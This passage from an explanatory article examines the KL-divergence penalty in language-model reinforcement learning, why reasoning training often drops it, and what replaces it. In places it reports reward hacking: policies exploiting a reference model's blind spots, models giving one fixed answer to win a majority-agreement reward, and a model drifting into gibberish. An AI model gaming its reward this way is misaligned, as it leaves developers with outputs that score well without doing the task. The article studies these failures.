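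The closest theoretical support comes from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which considers a reference model that predicts by weighing every explanation consistent with what it has seen. In unfamiliar situations, this model can't rule out simple behaviours, even ones that the people it imitates would never choose. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the reference stays below a limit. This limit depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the situation, not on how long the behaviour lasts. They also fine-tuned a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference and found that it exploited the reference's failure to rule out simple behaviours. Repetition is among the simplest behaviours, but their argument is general and does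 not single out loops.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) appears to show the opposite, but its proof may not apply to loops. The paper studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can earn this reward with little penalty by always giving the same final answer, because that changes only a few tokens. The paper proves that collapsing the reasoning as well would incur a penalty that grows in proportion to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that the policy departs from the reference model at a fixed share of positions, but the two models' predictions are largely the same once a loop is under way.

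The experimental evidence is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues' penalised models repeated themselves very little within their summaries, which were at most 75 tokens long. Luo and colleagues' distilled models, also trained with a penalty, repeated themselves little too, though the added example solutions may explain much of this. The household and shopping agents repeated themselves despite a weak penalty. A useful test would be to train the same model with several values of β and record separately how often loops begin and how long they last.

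### Why reasoning training often drops it

Lambert writes that most training with rewards from human preferences still used the penalty in 2026. Practice is more divided when a program checks the answers. The original GRPO objective included the penalty, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as a common addition in this setting. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it as too conservative for long reasoning. DAPO is a prominent example.

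One reason to omit the penalty is that its main purpose largely disappears when a program checks the answer. Checking whether a number equals 77 works equally well however strange the preceding text is. Omitting the penalty also saves memory, because developers no longer need to keep a reference model loaded.

The charge of conservatism is easy to illustrate. If the highest reward is 1 and the lowest is 0, a policy can't gain from a change that costs more than 1 point, so its KL divergence can't usefully exceed 1/β. With a β of 0.05, that is 20 nats for the whole answer. Over 10,000 tokens it allows only 0.002 nats per token, a small fraction of the drift at which the LoRA runs did best. (Many versions of GRPO average the penalty over tokens, which makes the budget for long answers larger.)

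In principle, though, 20 nats is plenty. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a policy that wrote only its correct solutions, in their original proportions, would be 4.6 nats from the original model. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than sampling many answers and keeping the best, which reaches only about 10 nats even with 60,000 samples. The penalty is probably too conservative in practice because it applies to all the drift that training causes, including drift that doesn't increase reward.

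Removing the penalty entirely has a drawback, because the objective then does nothing to preserve the variety of the model's solutions. If the penalty stays but its weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches one that writes only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the starting model, which preserves that variety.

No single measure fully replaces the penalty. Developers rely on the checker to define success and on clipping or a similar limit to control how fast the model changes. Some add measures against falling entropy or excessively long outputs. Developers can also keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning, which Lambert describes as a way to maintain coherence.

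Reinforcement learning may also limit drift by itself. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found that when several policies would solve a new task, training on the model's own samples tends to reach one close to the starting model. The amount of drift was a very good predictor of how much the model forgot about earlier tasks. But this tendency offers little protection when the reward favours gibberish, because it applies only to the choice among successful policies. GPT-2 was learning from its own samples when it began producing its string of adverbs.

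A checker that looks only at the final answer also misses gibberish that a KL penalty would heavily penalize. When the DAPO team found gibberish in their model's longest answers, they reweighted the loss, as described earlier, and did not restore the KL penalty.
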